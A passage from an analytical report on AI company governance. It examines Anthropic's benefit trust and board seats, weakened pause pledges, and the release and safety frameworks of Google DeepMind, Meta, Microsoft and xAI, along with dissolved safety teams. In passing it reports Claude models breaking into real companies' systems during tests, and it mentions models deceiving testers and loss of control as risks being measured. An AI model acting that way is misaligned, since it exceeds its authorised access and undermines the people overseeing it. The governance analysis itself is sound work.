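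Employees could threaten to leave with or without Class E. A formal vote might even be better than a revolt, because staff could express disagreement without bringing down the company. The trustees would also learn in advance whose support they needed, which OpenAI's board learned too late.

### How the trust has used its appointments

The trust gained each power well before using it. It could elect its first director in 2023 but didn't until 2024. It became entitled to elect a majority of the board no later than November 2024, but the exact date is uncertain because Longterm Wiki's entries differ on how to read the charter.

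| Date | Event | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The trust may elect one director | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins the board | 1 |
| November 2024 at the latest | The trust may elect a majority | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joins | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joins | 4 |
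| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 |
| October 7, 2026 | Kreps's seat is still empty | 3 |

Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't say that the trust had elected him, but loops inferred that it had, because the other directors' seats were accounted for. If that is right, the trust waited at least 17 months to elect the majority it was entitled to, kept it for less than seven weeks, and then went without it for more than four months. Anthropic still met its 2023 promise, because the trust had the power to elect a majority well within four years.

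The vacancy could have affected a close vote. The board had six directors, so the three elected by the trust could tie with the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected. The charter let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie in favour of release. A fourth director elected by the trust could have made the vote four to three for delay.

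No such vote is known, and directors don't necessarily vote in blocs. Liddell or Hastings might agree with Amodei more often than Razavi does. The trustees may also have preferred a long search to a poor appointment, and could have filled the seat quickly if they had expected a fight. But they couldn't count on having enough time, since OpenAI's board crisis lasted five days and finding a qualified director usually takes much longer.

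Two of the trust's choices, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and a third, Hastings, is the lead independent director. The trust's appointments have affected who oversees safety at board level, whether or not its directors have ever outvoted the founders. Narasimhan's experience at Novartis could be useful, because drug companies also have to decide when a potentially dangerous product is ready for release. All three have run large organisations or advised powerful people, but none is known for AI safety research.

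### The trustees

The trust has lost most of its specialist knowledge of AI safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." The original five were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
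- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US

Christiano, whom Anthropic chose for its trust, had the deepest technical background in AI safety of the trustees. He has since left, and in September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which gives him a direct say in whether OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, releases a model.

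Shah is the only original trustee still serving. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Stubbs uses AI in his research and has written about the difficulty of reproducing results when models give different answers to the same question. This technical experience is only loosely related to judging whether a model might deceive the people testing it.

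Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports this view. Still, the trustees mainly choose directors, and a former central banker like Bernanke may judge directors better than a machine learning researcher would. Bernanke has also made unpopular decisions under pressure from politicians and markets. The trustees can ask Anthropic for information and resources, so they could consult technical experts without appointing one as a trustee. Their lack of technical expertise would matter more if Anthropic's staff assured them that a model was safe and none of them could judge the evidence.

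Turnover is another weakness. Stubbs filled one of two empty seats in October 2026, just before Anthropic filed for its listing. The other had been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which is supposed to leave them free to challenge its executives. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with those executives. One such move doesn't show that Cuéllar or any other trustee withheld criticism, and his experience on the trust could make him a more careful executive. A waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for Anthropic would remove the doubt.

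### The trust and the pause pledge

The clearest test of the trust so far came when Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy as stating that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's ability to scale them outran its safeguards. Employees seem to have considered this a firm promise. One longtime critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

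Anthropic removed the promise in version 3 of the policy, in February 2026. By then the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, up from about $4 billion when it made the promise, so it had far more to lose by keeping its word.

Under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic's board had to consult the trustees before approving changes, so they could object but had no veto. They have not objected publicly. They may have agreed that pausing alone would only let less careful developers take the lead, or have objected privately and been overruled. The directors they had elected couldn't have outvoted the rest of the board that month, because the trust had filled only three of its four board seats.

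If the trustees did support the change, the trust worked as designed but didn't preserve the promise. Its purpose doesn't require the trustees to defend any particular commitment. They have to consider the public's long-term benefit, and reasonable trustees might decide that ending a reckless rival's lead would benefit the public more than a pause. Giving trustees this discretion is a sensible way to run a company, but it makes the company's promises less reliable, because the public can't predict what the trustees will consider beneficial in three years.

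The new policy also gives the trust powers that are more direct than electing directors. The trustees must approve decisions that rest heavily on a comparison with competitors, and they can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. But the same policy removed a fixed rule, and fixed rules are easier for outsiders to enforce. Under the 2023 text, the trustees could have asked whether the required safeguards were in place, whereas they now have to judge whether competitors are dangerous enough to justify taking a risk, largely from what Anthropic tells them.

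An approval would be the most useful evidence yet of how the trust behaves, particularly if the trustees published their reasons. They could do so in the trust's commentary, which appears at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish the report every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". A commentary that mentioned a disagreement would be stronger evidence of the trustees' independence than a favourable one.

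### Is the trust too weak?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made an early criticism that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic hadn't published. In the discussion that followed, one commenter distinguished governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that is "ineffective in practice". Anthropic's trust faces some version of both complaints.

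Anthropic responded to criticism of the trust's design in advance. It called the trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Few companies get such an unusual structure right at the first attempt, so the designers wanted an override that could be used to fix it or to remove trustees who turned out to be incompetent. They made the override harder to use as the trust's power grew. This is a reasonable answer to the objection to having any override. Without one, trustees who choose their own successors could control the board of a trillion-dollar company indefinitely, and nobody could remove them.

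The reply is less convincing about who can use the override. A rule requiring nearly all shareholders to agree would protect the trust from both founders and investors. If the founders can overrule the trust with their own employees' support, it is a much weaker check on the people who run the company. The trust and the founders' share both protect Anthropic from outside investors, so they largely duplicate each other. But the founders could still make a careless decision for reasons other than investor pressure, such as optimism about their own safeguards or a wish to beat OpenAI, and only the trust is in a position to check them.

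In theory, the Trust could do so by having the directors it chose dismiss the chief executive. All four would have to agree, since a single defection would leave them with three votes out of seven. The OpenAI directors who removed Altman also needed all four of their votes. Anthropic's trustees could replace a director who refused, subject to the employee vote, but any change of directors would forewarn management. Anthropic's staff could also revolt, as OpenAI's did.

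Anthropic has said that it doesn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees are meant to act in extreme events, such as a choice between evaluating a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market. Given that limited role, it is unsurprising that no account describes them removing a director, refusing to reappoint one or publicly criticising the company. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that a financially disinterested body will visibly intervene at least once, because informal advice could have prevented some disputes.

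The reply doesn't account for the empty seats. A body meant for emergencies has to be ready for them, and for much of 2026 the trust lacked a filled majority on the board. During that time, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, and Anthropic weakened its pause pledge and prepared for a huge stock market listing. If the trustees considered their majority important, we would expect them to have filled it within weeks. The delay suggests that they trusted the founders, that Anthropic didn't press them to hurry, or that good candidates were hard to find. None of these is a scandal, but each would mean that the trust had less effect than its legal powers suggest.

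### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

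Anthropic took this costly step without waiting for competitors. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. Anthropic's policy no longer promised a unilateral pause, so the delay went beyond its written commitments. Counting kept and broken promises would miss both the delay and the weakening of the pledge.

But the delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can find better methods during the delay and use them when training begins. Its competitors also haven't agreed to wait.

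The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness in its security, because the next model could then be safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. To judge that, we would need to know what Anthropic planned to fix, whether it finished the work by January and whether it would have extended the delay if it hadn't.

The decision looks like an executive's choice. Amodei announced it, and nothing so far suggests that the trustees or the directors they elected asked for it. He had warned about AI risks long before the trust had any power, so this is what we would expect from the selection effect. Executives at OpenAI, which has no such trust, also slowed some of their training in August 2026.

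Anthropic's structure could still have made the choice easier. In an ordinary listed company, shareholders might punish a chief executive who postponed the next product less than two weeks after selling them stock. Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote Amodei out, and its status as a PBC lets the board cite public benefit as a reason for the delay. But the founders' 50.1% and the trust's four seats both protect him from being voted out, so we can't credit the trust alone. Meta's founder also controls a majority of the votes, and could order a similar delay without a trust or a public purpose in the company's charter.

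Money may have mattered at least as much as votes. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and was generating cash in the first half of 2026, so it didn't depend on its next investor the way Weiss's imaginary startup did. Its suppliers still have some leverage. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic has redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would put some of that money at risk.

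A delay that Amodei opposed would be much better evidence for the trust. If the directors it elected forced him to extend the pause beyond January, or refused to let training begin until the security work was complete, we could attribute the result to a power that most companies' boards don't have. The board's minutes might already show whether any director asked for the first six weeks of the pause.

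## Developers inside larger companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI develop AI inside larger businesses, with no charity or trust to appoint their directors. Google DeepMind and xAI are units of a parent company, while Meta and Microsoft run their own AI labs. Google DeepMind came third in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Meta fourth and xAI seventh, which suggests that being part of a larger business doesn't determine how a developer behaves. The Institute didn't grade Microsoft.

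### Who can stop a release

Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision on a release or who can veto it. The table shows how much the four companies have disclosed.

| Developer | Who approves a release | Who reviews safety | Stated role of the parent's board | Who controls the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Internal councils | No stated power over releases | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
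| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The same two officials, with advice from other teams | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Internal experts, with checks by internal audit | Oversees the framework in general terms | Nobody |
| xAI | Not named | Unnamed "risk owners" | None | Elon Musk |

Google's February 2025 framework named three internal councils that might review its response to a dangerous model. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still couldn't tell which of Google's internal bodies, if any, could halt a release that senior executives wanted.

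Meta is clearer about who decides, but it leaves most of the decisions to two people. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, which determines the safeguards it needs. Either of them can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, a job Meta created in 2025 for the head of the lab that builds the models. Meta is also writing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework to the same two officials and an internal governance team.

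Microsoft separates these jobs a little more. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), executives receive a written recommendation with arguments that a model's risk is low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. Experts outside the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, and internal auditors can check whether staff followed the process.

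None of the four frameworks explicitly gives directors the power to stop a model, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. Directors can generally overrule executives anyway, but no procedure brings a release to them for a decision. To stop one, a director would first have to find out about the danger and then persuade the rest of the board to act, possibly within days.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

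DeepMind's founders wanted a structure that would limit Google's control. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had since spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One idea was a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

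DeepMind had little bargaining power with Google because it lost £477 million in 2019 and Google covered its costs. This fits Weiss's argument that power belongs to whoever a company can't do without. The founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have needed another backer willing to pay that much for research that produced few products to sell.

The failed bid helps us examine the selection effect. Anthropic's founders cared about safety and got the structure they wanted, whereas DeepMind's founders wanted a similar structure and didn't get it. If structure made a large difference, DeepMind should have a much worse record than OpenAI and Anthropic. In the index it is close behind OpenAI, which suggests that its leaders' priorities and Google's resources can achieve much of the same result without it. However, the founders may not have wanted independence only for safety, since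 managers of many subsidiaries would like less interference from the parent company.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, which builds the Gemini models. He had long worried about AI risks, and the merger gave him more authority over Google's most powerful systems, but it also made him responsible for keeping up with OpenAI. DeepMind could previously spend years on a scientific problem such as predicting the shapes of proteins. It now supplies the models behind Google's search engine and other products, so a delay for safety testing affects much more of Google's business.

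Google's safety framework now covers more risks, but its promise to pause has weakened. The first version, in May 2024, said Google would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a danger threshold before its safeguards were ready. Later versions dropped that wording. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to the risks it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI also weakened their pledges, so DeepMind's lack of independence can't fully explain why Google weakened its own.

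### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It had promised in the White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluation results. When *TechCrunch* asked about the missing report in early April, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow once the model was generally available.

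Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. According to *Time*, they objected that the public had waited more than a month for details of the safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute had examined its models.

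Google's defence depends on distinguishing experimental releases from public ones, but it offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers immediately and to free users within days. At that scale, people face the same risks whatever Google calls the release, and they need the test results before they start using the model. The distinction would make sense for a company that shows an unfinished model to a few hundred testers and writes its report after learning from them.

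Neither set of commitments includes a deadline for these reports, so we can't call the delay a clear breach. Google at first did less than most readers of its promises would have expected, but later did most of what it had promised. A stricter commitment would require the report on the day the public can first use a model, whatever the developer calls the release.

The episode also doesn't show that Google overruled DeepMind. Neither company has described a disagreement over the timing, and Hassabis's own staff may have chosen it. OpenAI, which a charity still fully controlled, released GPT-4.1 without a system card that same spring.

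### Meta's new framework and its better rank

Meta replaced its framework on April 8, 2026, the day it introduced its Muse Spark model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". It is more rigorous than the old one in some ways and less rigorous in others.

Meta's framework now covers loss of control as well as biological, chemical and cyber threats. Meta promises a preparedness report for each major release, with its test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. It also promises to publish a description of how each model should behave and to test whether the model behaves that way. Meta's earlier framework, version 1.1, applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, so a model slightly behind them could fall outside it.

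Meta also changed the threshold for compulsory safeguards. The old threshold covered only models that would "uniquely" enable a dangerous act. Under version 2, a model reaches the "High" level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" remains in only one of the two tests for the higher "Critical" level. Meta also no longer treats a danger as already existing merely because another general-purpose AI system could create it.

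The required response became softer, however. Meta headed its instructions for the Critical level "Stop development" in version 1.1 and "Develop with Mitigations" in version 2. Meta must still have working safeguards before it continues, but engineers who no longer have to justify restarting may treat continuing as the normal course. Meta also promises to protect such a model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows it to decide that good security costs too much.

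Fortune (2026) reports that Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark under the new framework before releasing it. Because the framework and the model came out together, outsiders couldn't check whether Meta had settled the rules before it saw the results. The next model will be a better test because the framework is already public. Meta must publish its preparedness reports "in a timely manner", with no fixed deadline, and it can try a model on a limited percentage of users before the report appears, so a dispute like the one over Gemini could easily happen again.

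Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, but its grade improved by only one step, from D to D+. One of the two companies it overtook was xAI, whose grade fell from D to F. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with more detailed threat modelling, more internal and external testing, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophic harm. But reviewers faulted it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can discourage former employees from speaking up.

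Zuckerberg's control of Meta and the company's legal form stayed the same throughout these changes, so neither can explain why its safety work improved. More likely causes are the new managers who rebuilt Meta's AI operation over the nine months before Muse Spark, and the laws in California and Europe that began to require published frameworks.

### Microsoft as developer and shareholder

Microsoft trains its own AI models, sells OpenAI's models and owns a large part of OpenAI. The two companies shared the deployment safety board that features in accounts of OpenAI's 2023 crisis. The board was supposed to review the most capable models before either company released them.

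In the best-known case, Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that a small number had, and said the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand but approved them afterwards. Microsoft broke an internal rule, and the tests took place before the White House commitments, so it didn't break a public promise. But the case shows that a joint safety board can fail when one partner can launch a product without asking the other.

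Microsoft's current framework doesn't mention the joint board. It mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself. It applies to another company's model only if Microsoft adapts the model using more than a third of the computing power originally used to train it. When the original figure is unknown, Microsoft assumes 10²⁵ calculations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary adjustments to an OpenAI model would fall far below that. Microsoft's broader AI rules still apply to such a model, but OpenAI still makes the main decision about catastrophic risk.

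Microsoft distributes OpenAI's models and owns shares in the company, so it may lose sales and share value if OpenAI's safety committee delays a model. It doesn't have to disclose this interest in its own framework. Microsoft also has some power over OpenAI's directors. Dismissing one takes two-thirds of shareholders' votes, and Microsoft held roughly 27% of the shares when OpenAI restructured. If each share carries one vote, Microsoft could supply about two-fifths of the votes needed to remove a cautious director. It couldn't block a dismissal alone, but it could if the Foundation also opposed it, because the other investors would fall short of two-thirds. No shareholder vote to dismiss a director is known.

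Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until it has better safeguards. It left this promise in place when it revised its framework in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. So Microsoft, an ordinary listed company with no controlling shareholder, retained a commitment that Anthropic, which has a public purpose and a trust, gave up.

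The comparison makes Microsoft look better than it should, because a pledge to pause is easy to keep until a company builds a model dangerous enough to trigger it. Microsoft has relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, while Anthropic builds some of the most advanced models in the world. Microsoft also considers how much danger a model adds beyond tools that are already available, so a careless rival's release could make Microsoft's own model look acceptable. And it hasn't yet set thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation, although it added both to its list of risks in February. We would learn much more if Microsoft trained a leading model of its own and then had to decide whether to pause.

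### xAI before and after SpaceX

xAI has changed its legal form more often than the other three, and it has revised its safety framework several times. The table puts the two histories side by side.

| Date | Legal form or ownership | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ordinary Nevada corporation | None |
| April 2023 | Benefit corporation | None |
| May 2024 | Ordinary corporation again | Signs the Seoul commitments |
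| February 2025 | No change | Draft covering future models only |
| March 2025 | Buys X, formerly Twitter | No change |
| August 2025 | No change | First final version, with numerical limits |
| December 2025 | No change | Revised for California law, with the same limits |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | No change |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market | New version without the limits |

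xAI began on March 9, 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, Nevada's business portal. It published no safety framework during the 13 months it had benefit status. Few developers had one then, so we can't blame the legal form, but nothing suggests that benefit status made xAI more careful either.

The clearest broken promise was xAI's. Its February 2025 draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", and xAI said it planned to release an updated version within three months but took six. xAI was then an independent company, with no parent company that could have sped up or delayed the work.

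xAI's August 2025 framework contained two numerical conditions for releasing a model, which few developers have offered. The first was that the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. The second used MASK, a test that asks a model something neutrally and then again under pressure to lie. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

These limits were lenient. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would have passed. If a model answers 5% of forbidden questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Still, MASK is a public test, so an outsider with access to the model could have checked whether xAI met the MASK limit. Outsiders couldn't check the limit on answering forbidden questions in the same way, because xAI measured it with an internal set of questions. xAI's December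 2025 framework kept both limits.

They are missing from xAI's June 2026 framework, its first since SpaceX took over. The framework does contain a firmer promise, that xAI "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it finds the risks acceptable. Earlier frameworks had no such condition for continuing development. But xAI doesn't say how much risk is acceptable or who decides, so outsiders would struggle to prove that it broke the promise. xAI says some of the new terminology comes from the European Union's code of practice, which suggests that regulation influenced the revision at least as much as the new owner did.

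The 2025 versions also let employees report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. The June 2026 framework mentions staff raising problems but doesn't repeat the promise of protection. Earlier that month, a former engineer sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The lawsuit gives only his side, and its timing doesn't show that it was connected to the revision.

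xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh in the index came too early to reflect the new framework. The reviewers' evidence ended on June 3, and the framework took effect on June 30. Reviewers based their low grades on other problems. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to its release decisions. They also cited reports that people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people, including children.

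Staff losses may partly explain xAI's lower rank. In March 2026, after a series of departures, Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The merger, the departures and xAI's failure to answer the Institute's survey all happened within a few months, so we can't tell how much each contributed to it.

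xAI now operates as SpaceXAI LLC and calls itself SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). Anyone comparing its promises over time has to follow them through three names and at least four changes of form or ownership. A new owner could easily let an old promise lapse without announcing it.

### Do developers inside larger companies do worse?

If independence helps, independent developers should have kept similar promises better than developers inside larger companies. The next table groups companies by whether they were independent at the time. OpenAI counts as independent because the charity that controls it has no other business.

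| Promise | Inside a larger company | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit | Google, Meta and Microsoft did | OpenAI and Anthropic did; xAI had only a draft |
| Report safety tests when releasing a major model in 2025 | Google was about three weeks late with Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1; xAI released Grok 4 without one |
| Pause if a model becomes too dangerous | Google and Meta weakened their pledges; Microsoft kept its pledge | OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their pledges |

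These cases don't support the prediction that developers inside larger companies keep fewer commitments. The companies with parents or large existing businesses did at least as well as the independent companies on each promise, though a few cases can't establish that they are more reliable. The second row also leaves out releases that went smoothly. Anthropic regularly publishes its reports when it releases a model, so a full count might favour the independent companies.

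A large company has some advantages. Microsoft already had internal auditors, lawyers and a system for reporting misconduct before it wrote an AI safety framework. A startup has to build these while trying to survive. Google, Meta and Microsoft are very profitable and can pay for a delay themselves, so an outside investor can't threaten to close them, as in Weiss's example.

That advantage depends on the parent's finances. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It also had a contract to supply Anthropic with $1.25 billion of computing power a month, so xAI's parent was earning a large share of its income from one of xAI's competitors. The $75 billion SpaceX raised in June eased the financial pressure, but a parent that spends this quickly can't tolerate expensive delays as easily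 as Google can.

A large company also has a reputation to protect across all its products, though this may matter less than it seems. The Future of Life Institute mentions a jury's $375 million finding against Meta over child safety, which is less than Meta's average daily revenue. A penalty of this size might persuade a startup to change its whole approach, but a company as large as Meta can pay it and carry on as before.

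The main argument against large parent companies is that they already have products to put each new model into. Google wants Gemini in its search engine, Meta wants its models in its social networks, and Musk's companies put Grok on X. xAI described public use of Grok on X as a way to identify risks more quickly. Such use can reveal problems that tests miss, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

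DeepMind and xAI also have no purpose of their own that outranks their parent's. If a DeepMind manager thinks a model's release should be delayed and Google disagrees, no charter requires Google's directors to put safety first, whereas OpenAI's directors have that duty. This difference would matter most in an open conflict between a lab and its parent, and neither DeepMind nor xAI has had one over a release.

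### Does founder control explain more?

Founders control three of the four companies, so founder control alone can't explain why their records differ. The founders differ in how closely they run the business. Page and Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, but Sundar Pichai is chief executive. Zuckerberg both controls and runs Meta. At SpaceX, Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

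Google DeepMind scored highest of the three in the index and xAI lowest, so the scores fall as one founder's personal power increases. This pattern is suggestive but far too weak to rely on, because three companies can be ranked in only six orders and chance would produce this one about 17% of the time.

Musk's position is the most extreme. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reports that fund overseers objected that he could lose his job only by voting against himself. They calculated that he would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity.

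SpaceX's merger with xAI offers a rough way to separate the effect of founder control from the effect of being part of a larger company. SpaceX's filing describes the two businesses as "under common control" because Musk ran both. The merger made xAI a subsidiary of a company with different interests, but Musk stayed in charge. Before the merger, xAI had missed its own deadline and released Grok 4 without a model card. Belonging to SpaceX therefore can't have caused those failures, and Musk's leadership is a more plausible cause.

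But founder control makes a company follow its founder's wishes, whatever they are. Zuckerberg could order Meta to hold back a model or cancel the new framework, and no investor could stop him. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its executives have to satisfy a board and a large group of investors, which makes its safety commitments less likely to improve or collapse suddenly. A safety commitment at a founder-controlled company may last only as long as the founder wants to keep it, and people relying on the commitment can't see that risk in its text.

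## Reorganizations that dissolve safety teams

A founder's or director's support isn't enough to keep a safety commitment, because someone also has to do the work. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The commitment can lose its owner in four steps:

1. One team takes on the job. It hires specialists, gets a budget for computing power and learns which test results are worrying.
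2. Managers dissolve the team and spread its members among groups that build products.
3. The specialists have new managers and new deadlines, and some of them leave the company.
4. The promise stays on the company's website, but it is no longer anyone's main job. When the next model is ready, an engineer may run the old tests without noticing that they have become too easy.

A company can dissolve a safety team without announcing a revision to its safety commitments, so outsiders may not be able to tell when it broke them. A scorecard that relies on published policies would miss the change.

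Legal form may do little to prevent companies from dissolving safety teams, because a chief executive can normally reorganize staff without a vote of the board or the shareholders. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a right to approve safety and security actions, but OpenAI hasn't said whether those include dissolving a safety team.

### Seven reorganisations

| Team and date | Legal form at the time | What the team was responsible for | Where the staff went | Company's reason | What happened to the commitment |
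|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, March 2023 | Listed company | Helping product teams apply Microsoft's AI principles | Lost their jobs | Company-wide layoffs | Another office kept the rules |
| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Listed company under founder control | Finding problems such as bias in Meta's AI | Mostly to AI product teams | To bring them closer to product development | No specific promise to trace |
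| Google, Responsible Innovation, January 2024 | Listed company under founder control | Reviewing projects against Google's AI principles | Mostly to Trust and Safety | Not known | Google dropped one of the principles in 2025 |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Company under a charity's full control | Research with 20% of OpenAI's secured computing power | Other OpenAI teams | Closer ties between safety work and model development | No named owner; the four years end in July 2027 |
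| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Company under a charity's full control | Advice on preparing for AGI | Partly to the chief economist; the rest unclear | Its leader resigned | No measurable promise to trace |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, February 2026 | PBC under a charity | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Other roles at OpenAI | Routine reorganisation | Its leader got a new role, then left |
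| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 (OpenAI denies disbanding it) | PBC under a charity | Assessing catastrophic risks | Existing teams, by subject | Deeper integration | Work continues under several leaders |

Microsoft kept its AI rules when it dissolved its Ethics and Society team, which had helped apply them. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven shortly before the layoffs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its policies, and said it had added people elsewhere to work on responsible AI. The layoffs came four months before the White House commitments, so the team can't have been responsible for keeping them.

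Meta had already signed the White House commitments when it broke up its Responsible AI team. We don't know whether the team was responsible for carrying out any of them. Google's team reviewed projects against principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google removed that pledge about a year after splitting the team, but may well have removed it even if the team had stayed together.

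OpenAI's smaller teams are also hard to connect to a particular promise. AGI Readiness mainly gave advice. Fortune (2024) reported that part of its work moved to OpenAI's chief economist when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the Mission Alignment team worked to make its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", but others say the team explained the company's mission to staff and the public. If it mostly did the latter, dissolving it would have had little effect on safety testing. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned about five months later, according to Gizmodo.

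### The promise of 20% of computing power

The Superalignment team is the best case for studying this mechanism, because OpenAI's promise to it specified an amount and a period. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power, mainly time on specialised chips called GPUs.

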